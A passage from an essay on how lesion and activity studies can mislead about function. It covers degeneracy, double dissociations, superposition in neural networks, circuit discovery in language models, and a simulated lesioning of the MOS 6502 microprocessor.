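In his more radical "massive redeployment" hypothesis, Michael Anderson expects a typical brain region to support many functions, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and evolution should have reused old circuits wherever possible. He also predicts that newer abilities draw on more widely scattered regions, and cites imaging evidence that language uses more scattered regions than perception or attention. That evidence depends on how researchers labelled the tasks, so it can't show whether the regions perform many operations or one operation with many uses.

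Single neurons can show a related property called mixed selectivity, in which they respond to a combination of variables. A neuron in the prefrontal cortex might respond to a certain picture only during a certain task. An experimenter who used only that task would mistake the neuron for a picture detector.

### Degeneracy, redundancy and overdetermination

*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, uses boats to distinguish redundancy from degeneracy. Twin engines are redundant because they are copies of each other, while sails and oars are degenerate because they are different structures that can both propel the boat. This matters in experiments because copies tend to fail under the same conditions. Both engines stop when the fuel runs out, but the oars still work when the wind drops. Testing under varied conditions can therefore reveal that a system has two different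 mechanisms.

Some neuroscientists use "redundancy" in another sense. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) uses it to mean inefficiency. For example, being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, while using both hands when one would do is redundancy.

Overdetermination concerns the causes of a particular event. If a boat reaches harbour using both its sails and its oars, and either alone would have brought it there, its arrival is overdetermined. If the oars lay unused, the boat still had degeneracy, because the oars could also have brought it there, but only the sails caused its arrival.

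If a boat loses its sail, a crew that was already rowing hard enough can carry on as before, but a crew that kept the oars as a backup has to start rowing. A researcher who records the remaining parts after a removal can look for such a change. In artificial networks, this change is one form of self-repair.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose two parts, A and B, support a behaviour. In a series design the behaviour needs both, and in a parallel design it needs only one. The table gives the success rate after each removal.

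| Parts removed | Series design | Parallel design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% |

In the parallel design, removing either part alone has no effect, but removing both eliminates the behaviour. The losses from removing the parts one at a time therefore add up to zero, even though A and B together produce all of the behaviour. In the series design, the same sum is 200%. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order of removal, assign half the behaviour to each part in both designs.

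Patients' brain damage is not under the experimenter's control, so what matters is how often both parts are damaged together. The neuroscientists Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping*, express the two designs as rules for the probability of a deficit. If damage affects A with probability a and B with probability b, independently, then:

Series: P(deficit) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Parallel: P(deficit) = ab

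If each probability is 10%, the series design gives a deficit in 19% of patients and the parallel design in 1%. Among 1,000 patients with the parallel design, about 180 would have lost exactly one part and would perform normally, and about ten would have lost both. A study of 30 such patients would have a 74% chance of including nobody with both lesions, in which case it would show no sign that either part mattered.

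An experimenter working on an artificial network can remove any combination of parts, but there may be too many combinations to try. A network with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If three parts can each support the behaviour alone, it will survive the removal of any two, so testing every pair will not reveal their role.

Price and Friston once hoped to combine scans with lesion studies to find the regions that are both necessary and sufficient for a task. They later called this misguided, because with degeneracy a task may not need any single region.

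### Two ways to read aloud

Price and Friston (2002) explain in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy* that neither scans of healthy people nor studies of patients with one damaged system will on their own reveal degeneracy, where either of two systems is enough to perform a task. If healthy people activate both systems, a scan can't show that either alone would have been enough. If a patient loses one system, the other may keep performance normal, leaving no deficit to investigate. Price and Friston recommend alternating between the two methods. Researchers can scan patients who still perform the task to see which regions they use, then look for patients who have lost those regions as well.

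*Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) adds that one of the alternative systems may be dormant while another works, or that different people may rely on different systems.

Reading aloud is a good test case because there are two ways to do it, and some letter strings allow only one. Readers can pronounce an invented word such as "gromp" only by converting letters into sounds. To pronounce "aisle" correctly, they have to recognise the word. They can read a regular, familiar word such as "ship" either way.

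In *Inter-subject variability in the use of two different neuronal networks for reading*, Seghier, Lee and colleagues (2008) scanned 43 skilled readers while they read familiar, regular words aloud with about 99% accuracy. They focused on two spots about 2.5 cm apart in the left occipito-temporal cortex. Earlier studies had linked the front spot to irregular words and the back one to invented words. Across readers, activity in one spot barely correlated with activity in the other (r = 0.15). Readers with more activity in the front spot also had more in parts of the left frontal lobe and in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, while those with more activity in the back spot had more in the parietal lobes.

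This suggests that people use two networks to different degrees for the same words, but it does not show that either network is sufficient. Some readers had high activity in both. Seghier and colleagues also timed 15 of the readers on irregular and invented words. Contrary to what the researchers expected, those who were relatively fast with irregular words showed more activity in the back network. The researchers suggested that greater activity might reflect greater effort. If it can, high activity in a network may mean either that the reader relies on it or that the reader uses it inefficiently.

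Group averages would hide such differences. Suppose ten people use only system A, with an activity of 10, and ten use only system B, also with an activity of 10. The average is 5 in each system, the same as if all twenty people used both at half strength. Noppeney, Penny and colleagues, in *Identification of degenerate neuronal systems based on intersubject variability*, therefore looked for several peaks in the distribution of activity across people by comparing a single bell curve with a mixture of several. Fischer-Baum, Kook and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Differences in the Neural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Single Word Reading*, grouped readers by their brain responses. The groups differed in the role of letter-to-sound conversion, but not in reading skill.

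Lesions provide a more direct test. Friston and Price describe one patient with damage to the left putamen and the neighbouring insula, and another with damage to the left parietal cortex. Both could read. A third patient had damage to all these regions and had trouble reading, as the parallel design predicts.

Three patients is a small sample, and the third may simply have lost more tissue. Karl Lashley concluded from experiments on rats that the amount of cortex removed mattered more than its location, although in a later analysis of some of his data, parietal damage impaired maze performance whatever its extent. The third patient is best compared with one who has equally extensive damage within a single reading pathway. Seghier and colleagues had predicted in 2008 that damage to both networks would disrupt reading more than damage to several parts of one.

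Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues (2012), in *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, studied a woman whose stroke had destroyed a golf-ball-sized part of that cortex. Nearly four years later she read 154 of 160 words correctly, but each extra letter slowed her by about 280 milliseconds. When she read short words in the scanner, signals appeared to bypass the damage through the left superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. The team found the same pathway in 29 healthy readers, and it was strongest in those with the weakest connections through the region she had lost.

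Her recovery alone would not show that the healthy brain has two systems. *Multiple neural systems sustaining cognitive functions* distinguishes between a dormant system that takes over immediately and a new one that develops as the brain slowly reorganises after an injury. The healthy readers' scans suggest that her bypass existed before the stroke. But she had severe difficulty reading at first and only partly recovered, so the bypass did not fully replace the damaged system.

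Temporary disruption leaves the brain no time to reorganise. *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* describes a patient who became unable to read letters and words as soon as clinicians stimulated this area, and again on different days. In that patient, no other system could take over at once. Reading therefore seems to be only partly degenerate, to an extent that depends on the person, the words and the time available for recovery.

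A behaviour that needs many parts (a series design) is easily mistaken for one that any of many parts can support (a parallel design). In *Beyond one-to-one mappings*, Nave, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 252 patients before and after surgeons removed slow-growing brain tumours. Changes in some test scores were associated with damage to a single structure, while changes in others, such as verbal fluency, were associated with damage to several. If each of those structures contributes to fluency, this looks more like a series design, because in a purely parallel system patients who lost only one structure would have performed normally.

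### Several concepts in one unit

Researchers call units that respond to unrelated concepts polysemantic. One explanation for them is that the network represents more features than it has units. This is called superposition. A network of four units could represent six concepts by assigning a different pair of units to each:

| Concept | Active units |
|---|---|
| French | 1 and 2 |
| Chemistry | 1 and 3 |
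| Baseball | 1 and 4 |
| Poetry | 2 and 3 |
| Tax law | 2 and 4 |
| Cooking | 3 and 4 |

Unit 1 responds to French, chemistry and baseball, which are unrelated. If the six concepts are equally likely and only one occurs at a time, activity in unit 1 raises the probability of French from one in six to one in three. Activity in both unit 1 and unit 2 makes French certain.

The code fails when concepts occur together, because different combinations can activate the same units. For example, a French recipe activates all four units, and so does a text about chemistry and tax. Superposition therefore works best when most concepts are absent most of the time. Real networks use graded activity and overlapping directions, but they have a similar trade-off between the number of features and interference among them.

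In this example, a broader label for unit 1, such as "French, chemistry or baseball", would be accurate but would not help much, because it's just a list. It's better to treat the pattern across two units as the part. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to attempt something similar in real networks.

### Several mechanisms within one task

Networks can also use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. Methods for finding circuits usually average the importance of each connection over many examples and return a single circuit. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when the examples don't share a mechanism. It scored each circuit by faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 means it does no better than the ablated baseline.

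One experiment used addition and a task about which object is in which box. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes. The box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. This circuit combined two mechanisms, since 15% of its connections had appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit, but that could not be inferred from its scores.

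Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They changed the wording, complexity or subject of the examples and found a circuit for each variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's examples. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

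The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other's. Even in those seven pairs, the circuits had a median overlap of 0.45, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit. For two circuits of equal size, this means that each shares about 62% of its connections with the other.

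This kind of diversity differs from degeneracy. If one mechanism handles 10% of the examples and no other can replace it, removing it lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. The model then fails on every example of one kind, but the small average loss may look like evidence that the part hardly matters or that another part compensated. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by the connections that matter for each before searching for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, to be tested further.

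### One operation with many uses

Price and Friston argued in 2005 that pluripotentiality may come from researchers' vocabulary for describing functions, called a cognitive ontology. Klein illustrates the idea with a computer subroutine for Fourier transforms, which convert a signal into its component frequencies. An image program uses the subroutine to find detail to discard, and an audio program uses it to separate channels. The subroutine performs the same calculation in both programs, though it seems to have two functions. Price and Friston proposed that the fusiform patch likewise has one function, "sensorimotor integration", in all the tasks that activate it.

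Klein objects that this label is too vague, since nearly all of the cortex integrates sensory and motor information. The label seems compatible with any theory of reading. He compares the region to a piston in a diesel truck, which normally drives the truck but slows it when the engine brake is on. A description that covers both roles, such as "speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady", applies to everything under the bonnet.

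The piston example doesn't fully support the point, however, because "transfers energy between the gas in a cylinder and the crankshaft" also covers both uses and is not true of the radiator. An abstract label can be informative if it describes what a part does to its inputs. Price and Devlin (2011), in *The Interactive Account of ventral occipitotemporal contributions to reading*, offer a more specific proposal for the area around the fusiform patch, which is that it combines visual features with predictions based on sounds, meanings and actions. Its apparent specialisation for spelling would then arise from its interactions with other regions.

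Klein prefers to assign functions within a context, much as Hutzler restricted reverse inference to a known task. But deciding which tasks share a context is difficult. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues compared responses to faces and houses and interpreted the difference as evidence of a specialised face module. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but treated recognising faces and recognising houses as one process that makes different demands in each case.

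A small example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a unit has three inputs, A, B and C, and is active when at least two of them are on. It computes "A and B" while C is off and "A or B" while C is on. If one researcher studied the unit with C off and another studied it with C on, they would report different functions, and each would be correct for the condition they studied. The rule "at least two of three" explains both results. It also predicts that the unit will compute "B or C" while A is on, which neither researcher has tested.

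A real common operation should be simpler than the list of the part's functions and should predict the part's responses in tasks that researchers did not use to find it. These predictions make the claim of a single operation useful. We can always describe a part with fixed wiring by one rule if the rule can include conditions, such as "do this when C is off and that when C is on", but such a rule only restates the list of functions.

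More precise interventions can also help show whether a region has several functions or performs one operation that several tasks use. If one group of cells in the region processes words and another processes colours, silencing each group separately should impair different tasks. If all the cells contribute to one operation, silencing enough of them should impair every task that depends on it, unless another part can take over. A single mild disruption would not distinguish these cases, because tasks may need the operation to different degrees.

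The terms used to describe a function can also create apparent degeneracy. Genon and colleagues note that people can remember a pair of items either as a single unit or as two linked items, and that the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus. Two neural systems then support "remembering the pair", but each may perform a different operation. Reading "ship" aloud may be similar, because a person can do it either by converting the letters into sounds or by recognising the whole word.

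## Inferring function from what damage removes

People with damage to Broca's area often understand what others say but struggle to speak. It's natural to conclude that Broca's area produces speech, but that conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The damage is confined to Broca's area.
- The rest of the brain works as it did before the damage.
- The test isolates one function, so that anyone who fails it has lost that function.
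- The patient isn't failing merely because speaking is harder than understanding, or because the damage has weakened many abilities a little.

Strokes rarely stop at the edge of a region, and damage can also reduce activity in distant regions connected to the damaged one.

The assumption that the rest of the brain works as before has several names. According to Davies's *Double Dissociation*, the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza calls it transparency, and Max Coltheart calls it subtractivity. In Coltheart's version, brain damage can impair or delete components of the mind and the links between them, but can't add new ones. A patient who finds another way to do a task doesn't necessarily violate this assumption, because the workaround may use only components that were already there. Gregory's radio shows that the assumption may still not be enough to infer what a missing part did, because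 removing the capacitor adds nothing to the radio but makes the remaining components howl.

Researchers who generalise from patients to everyone else also assume that all healthy people have the same components. This assumption holds if people rely on two reading networks to different degrees, but not if some people lack one of them.

Few tests isolate a single function. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023) describes an argument that the loss of a function can depend on the situation. A patient may be unable to recall a word when asked to name something but recall it when scolding someone, so a naming test would give a misleading picture of which words the patient has lost.

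### Why one deficit is not enough

Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Running demands more of the knee, as Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, so the injury doesn't show that the knee is for running and plays no part in walking.

When damage impairs one task but not another, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. Tim Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so the patient need not have lost a part that reads them. Lashley found the same kind of pattern in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, seriously disturbed their ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as 50% did not affect their ability to run a simpler one. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore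 show a single dissociation between the two mazes, even if the same tissue served both.

In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test. Damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell shapes apart by sight. Teuber argued that even if these patients could still tell things apart by touch, sight might just be more vulnerable to the damage. He therefore asked for a second group of patients, with damage elsewhere, who struggled to tell things apart by touch but not by sight. He called the combination a double dissociation.

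Patients with damage to Broca's area and to Wernicke's area, a region further back in the left hemisphere, are the standard example:

| Damaged area | Producing speech | Understanding speech |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's area | Impaired | Spared |
| Wernicke's area | Spared | Impaired |

Damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding while sparing speech, which we would not expect if speaking were simply harder than understanding. General weakness can't easily explain the pattern either, because each group of patients does well on the task that the other finds difficult.

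According to Ramminger and colleagues, the physician Kurt Goldstein found that brain damage usually affects more than one function and rarely abolishes one while leaving all the others intact. So in practice, a double dissociation is often a difference of degree, and some of these differences have a simpler explanation.

### Opposite deficits from one damaged system

Shallice showed that two patients can have opposite deficits even if both have damage to the same system. Suppose one system supports two tasks. Performance on task 1 barely changes with mild damage but collapses with severe damage, while performance on task 2 declines steadily as damage increases.

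| | Damage to the system | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 30% | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Patient A may do better on task 1 than on task 2, and patient B better on task 2 than on task 1, even though patient A outperforms patient B on both. Shallice calls this a resource artefact because it depends only on how much of a shared resource each patient has left.

To rule out the possibility that the patients differ only in how much damage they have to a single resource, researchers have to compare them with each other on each task. Patient A must do better than patient B on task 1 and worse on task 2. Provided that more damage never improves performance, different amounts of damage to one resource can't produce this result, because the patient with less damage would do at least as well on both tasks.

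Some real patients pass this stricter test. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives the scores of two people with acquired reading disorders. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one type of word, which suggests that the brain has separate parts for reading abstract and concrete words.

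However, other designs can produce the same scores. Two tasks may share most of their components, or share all of them but depend on some to different degrees. Shallice adds a case in which the damaged parts do the same job. One person may be blind 15 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 9 degrees, and another may show the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the cells that respond to the two positions perform the same operation on different parts of the image.

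### A reading network with two shared pathways

In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut reproduced the opposite deficits of CAV and PW by damaging an artificial neural network that had no part reserved for either kind of word. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, had developed the network to study a disorder in which people misread words as others related in meaning, such as "river" as "ocean". They trained it on 40 short words, including pairs such as "tart" and "tact" that differ by one letter.

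The network represented a word's spelling with 32 units and its meaning with 98 units, each of which stood for a feature such as being soft or living. A direct pathway ran from the spelling units through ten hidden units to the meaning units, where it produced a rough version of the meaning. A clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to ten further units and back, refining the rough version over several cycles until the activity settled into a stable pattern. Another stage then converted the meaning into sounds.

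Davies reports that when Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the spelling units to the hidden units, the damage severely impaired the reading of abstract words but left concrete words relatively spared. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, in the other pathway, impaired concrete words more than abstract ones.

The explanation depends on how the researchers coded meaning. They gave concrete words many more features than abstract words, on the theory that concrete words have richer meanings. During training, the clean-up pathway learned to use these features to correct errors in concrete words. Abstract words had fewer features, so they relied more on the direct pathway. When Plaut damaged the direct pathway, the clean-up pathway could still correct many of the errors in concrete words. The network could still read many abstract words through the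 direct pathway when he damaged the clean-up pathway instead.

Plaut and Shallice found some evidence for this account in the undamaged network. Most clean-up units settled near 0 or 1 when the network read concrete words but tended to stay near 0.5 when it read abstract words, which suggests that they contributed less to reading abstract words. Plaut and Shallice had also predicted that abstract words would be better organised by meaning than concrete words before the clean-up pathway acted on them, but they found the opposite.

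Damage to two shared pathways can produce a double dissociation. As a simplified example, suppose each pathway contributes some support for a word, and the network reads the word correctly if their total support is at least 9.

| | Concrete word (direct + clean-up) | Abstract word (direct + clean-up) |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 4 + 8 = 12, correct | 8 + 4 = 12, correct |
| Direct pathway halved | 2 + 8 = 10, correct | 4 + 4 = 8, wrong |
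| Clean-up pathway halved | 4 + 4 = 8, wrong | 8 + 2 = 10, correct |

Both pathways contribute to both kinds of word, but halving either one impairs only one kind. Removing either pathway completely would make the network fail on both kinds, since no word would have more than 8. In this example, a researcher who varied the amount of damage could discover that the pathways are shared.

Bullinaria argues that the dispute over Plaut's result is mainly about the word "module", since the two damaged places do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. This seems right. The double dissociation correctly indicates that the network isn't uniform, but it can mislead about what each pathway does. Someone who labelled one pathway "abstract words" and the other "concrete words" would be naming the tasks used in the test rather than the pathways' operations. One pathway forms a first approximation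 of a word's meaning, and the other refines it.

### Chance, size and frequency

Malharin and colleagues tested whether a simpler network would also produce double dissociations. They connected 51 spelling units directly to 113 meaning units, and connected the meaning units to one another. They trained ten versions of the network and made ten copies of each, for a total of 100 simulated patients. They then randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one type.

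Damage to the connections among meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more than abstract words. Damage to the connections between spelling and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the simulated patients did worse on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues concluded that random damage to a single set of connections can produce a double dissociation.

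Their standard was generous, because a simulated patient could count towards a double dissociation if it did even slightly worse on one kind of word than on the other. Davies describes a stricter proposal that requires the difference between a patient's two scores to be statistically significant.

But even large differences can arise by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued they were the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose damage to one system impairs two tasks equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 1,000 patients, about 23 would do at least 20 points worse on task 1, and about 23 would do at least 20 points worse on task 2. If researchers published only the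 most striking cases, readers would see what looked like a convincing double dissociation.

Small networks are especially prone to such accidents. In earlier work, Bullinaria and Nick Chater found that apparent double dissociations turned into single dissociations as networks became larger and spread their processing over more units. In one comparison, many connections in a network with 30 hidden units each contributed more to an output unit than all the connections combined, because the other contributions partly cancelled out. Removing one such connection could change the answer. This was rare in a network with 100 hidden units. Plaut's hidden layers had only ten units each, but his explanation doesn't rely on chance, since it predicts which kind of word each lesion will usually impair.

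A researcher can also misidentify the property that makes some items vulnerable to damage, for example by mistaking a loss of rare verbs for a loss of regular ones. Virginia Marchman trained a network to form the past tense of English verbs and found that damage affected regular verbs more than irregular ones. Bullinaria points out that she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. In his own simulations, when frequency was equal, networks learned regular items faster and lost them later, but a large enough difference in frequency reversed the result. He also reports that damage spread throughout a single network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones.

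### What neuropsychologists claim for dissociations

Davies argues that neuropsychologists rarely treat a double dissociation as proof of separate modules, though much of this criticism assumes they do. Teuber did say that "conclusive proof" requires one, but he was writing about where functions are in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychology, which emerged in the 1960s, studies patients to learn about the components of the mind. Coltheart distinguishes it from the study of the brain, and the field's usual definition of a double dissociation omits Teuber's requirement that the two patients have damage in different places.

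On this view, a double dissociation is evidence that favours some theories over others. Shallice himself complained that researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as if they almost followed logically from one. Davies describes the method as inference to the best explanation, which is also how Coraci and colleagues defend reverse inference.

Patients with memory disorders show how well this can work. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M. fitted this theory because he could repeat six digits despite his amnesia. Then Elizabeth Warrington described a patient, KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally. Shallice told her this was theoretically impossible. They published the case together, and it shifted support towards theories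 in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that holds digits.

KF's case was persuasive because the existing theory ruled out such a patient. A dissociation is often more useful for refuting a theory than for showing what a component does. KF's scores suggest another route into long-term memory, but they don't show what operations take place along it.

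The kinds of errors patients make can provide further evidence. Another patient, GR, read "guilty" as "hangman" and "daughter" as "sister". Theories at the time held that readers must convert print into sound before they can reach a word's meaning. GR evidently reached something close to the meaning of "guilty" without producing any of its sounds, which suggests a direct route from print to meaning.

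Reading aloud shows the limits of this approach. One patient, KT, read all the regular and invented words in a test but only 47% of the irregular words. Another, WB, read 90% of real words but couldn't read even the simplest invented ones. Coltheart's dual-route model explains this with one route that looks up whole words and another that converts letters into sounds. The network proposed by Plaut and his colleagues also has two routes, one of which goes through meaning, but the other can learn to read both irregular and invented words. They attribute the loss of irregular words to damage to the route through meaning, which some people rely on more than others. Both models can account for both kinds of patient, so this double dissociation alone isn't enough to choose between them.

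Separating mind from brain also protects theories from some kinds of evidence. Coltheart and his colleagues could easily disable one route completely in a computer version of the dual-route model and leave the other intact. No known patient shows such an extreme pattern. Coltheart replied that whether brain damage could produce it depends on how the brain implements the two routes, which the model doesn't specify. The reply is fair, but it lets researchers count the patients they find in favour of the model without counting the absence of extreme cases against it. Davies suggests that knowing where the damage is can make a double dissociation more informative, which partly restores Teuber's original requirement.

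Caramazza prefers studies of individual patients, because people with the same diagnosis may have damage to different components, which would make their average score meaningless. This is a good reason not to rely on group averages, but studying single patients makes the bell-curve objection more serious, because any one patient may be an extreme case. Testing the patient again can confirm that the deficit is real. To find out whether it is an extreme result of a common kind of damage, researchers need to know how many similar patients don't have it.

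Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) discussed network models of spelling that blur the boundaries between modules, and argued that the behaviour of damaged systems would still constrain theories of this kind. Chater is more sceptical. He accepts that particular deficits can challenge particular models, but denies that double dissociation is a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure.

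Researchers can test that principle on a machine whose structure they already know. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a test in which researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system. The paper concludes that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules.

### Lesioning a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. Engineers understand it completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next one. It stores numbers in small memories called registers and does arithmetic in a dedicated unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from simple logic gates, which are built from transistors. A transistor is a switch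 that connects two wires when a third wire turns it on.

Another team had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 switching transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording used this work to simulate every transistor and wire while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated each game as a behaviour. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no controls. The chip only started each game and ran it for ten simulated seconds.

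In their lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as disabled if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| No game lost | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game lost | 186 | 5% |
| Two games lost | 200 | 6% |
| All three games lost | 1,560 | 44% |

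(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording know that no transistor is specialised for a game. Each one helps to carry out a simple operation, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. A game fails if starting it requires the damaged operation in a case where the damage changes the result. One transistor can therefore be necessary only for *Donkey Kong* and another only for *Space Invaders*, which would be a double dissociation. Someone reasoning as neuropsychologists sometimes do might then mistakenly call the first a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

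Binary addition shows how this can happen. To add 3 and 1, the chip adds 11 and 01 in binary. Both rightmost digits are 1, so the adder has to carry a 1 to the next column. To add 2 and 1, it adds 10 and 01 and carries nothing. Suppose one game requires 3 + 1 to start and another requires 2 + 1.

| Fault in the wire that carries from the rightmost column | 3 + 1 | 2 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 3 |
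| Stuck at 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Stuck at 1 | 4 | 5 |

If the wire is stuck at 0, only the first game fails, and if it is stuck at 1, only the second fails. Each fault could be caused by forcing a different transistor on, so damaging two transistors could produce a perfect double dissociation between the games even though both faults affect the same wire of the same adder.

The transistors whose damage had no effect are just as easy to misinterpret. A transistor might be essential for an instruction that none of the three games used while starting. Damaging it might also have spoiled a later frame, which Jonas and Kording's criterion would have missed. Conversely, a transistor whose damage stopped every game may not have performed an important operation itself. A transistor stuck on keeps two wires connected, which may send the wrong signal to many healthy transistors.

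### Recording from the chip

Jonas and Kording also recorded the activity of the undamaged chip. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its activity varies with some property, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording treated each time a transistor switched on as a nerve impulse, and plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the most recent pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suggest the tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game. If both brightness and a transistor's activity change from one stage to the next, they will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

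Several other analyses of the chip gave results like those from brains. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but treating the transistors as independent gave badly wrong predictions of the whole group's activity. Average activity in different areas of the chip had rhythms like those neuroscientists record from brain tissue. Researchers sometimes take such rhythms as clues to how brain regions compute or communicate, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation and revealed little about how it worked.

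Jonas and Kording then looked for communication between areas using Granger causality. In this method, area X "causes" area Y if the past activity of X and Y together predicts Y's future activity better than Y's past activity alone. The analysis correctly found, for example, that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers during *Pitfall*. It also found communication during *Donkey Kong* between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

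The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Two closely followed the chip's clock signals, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These are real and important features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording worked out what the patterns were by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew. They also chose the number six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. An analyst who didn't know the chip would have found regular patterns without knowing what they were for.

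An analysis of the wiring had similar limits. An algorithm sorted the transistors in one part of the chip into groups by their connections. Some groups matched real roles, such as storing a digital state or inverting a signal, even though all the transistors are physically of one type. But the sorting did not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

### Whether the chip was a fair test

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that when Jonas presented the study at a workshop, some people said they had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the study expressed what most thoughtful people in the field already believed, that current methods might never explain how the brain computes.

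Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison misleading because the brain is more variable than a chip and has more spare circuits that can compensate for damage. These differences are real, but they would make brain lesions harder to interpret.

Sejnowski's point about software is more serious. A chip runs any program without changing its circuits, so no transistor could have been dedicated to *Donkey Kong*. Learning does change the connections in a brain, so a group of neurons could become specialised for a task such as reading. The study therefore shows that a selective deficit can occur without a specialised part, but not how often this happens in brains. Training also changes the connections in artificial neural networks, so they too could develop specialised parts.

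Another objection is that games are poor tests of single operations. Jonas and Kording agree and say the lesion results would have been more meaningful if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They chose not to write simpler programs because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one operation at a time. That makes the study a reasonable test of how neuroscientists often work, but not of what the best lesion experiments can show.

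Single transistors may also be too small a unit to study. A stroke destroys far more than one neuron, and few neuroscientists would expect to learn much by removing neurons one by one from a human brain, although losing a single neuron can markedly change the behaviour of a worm or a fly. Jonas and Kording concede that damaging larger pieces, such as the whole graphics chip, might separate some broad functions, but they deny that locating a function amounts to understanding it. Larger lesions also wouldn't help much without better tasks. All three games probably need the arithmetic unit, so destroying it would most likely stop all of them, which is also what happened when Jonas and Kording disabled any one of 1,560 transistors.

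Jonas and Kording already knew how the chip worked when they judged that their results fell short of a satisfying understanding. They did not have anyone unfamiliar with the chip try to work out its design from the same data and test the resulting theory with new experiments.

A better experiment could have revealed at least some of the chip's operations. Suppose a researcher runs a program that adds every pair of numbers from 0 to 3, and damages a transistor so that the carry from the rightmost column is stuck at 0. The chip will get four of the 16 sums wrong, those in which both numbers are odd, and each answer will be too small by 2. If the carry is stuck at 1 instead, the other 12 sums will be wrong, each too large by 2. These errors strongly suggest that the damaged part affects a signal worth 2 that should be present only when both rightmost digits are 1. The researcher would have to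 suspect that the chip adds in binary, however, to recognise this signal as a carry. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip contained them.

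## How connections and correlated damage mislead

Jonas and Kording could damage one transistor and leave the others intact. Neurologists who study strokes have no such control. A stroke tends to destroy several regions at once, so researchers may attribute a symptom to the wrong one. Healthy regions that used to receive signals from a destroyed region may also behave differently and cause the patient's symptoms.

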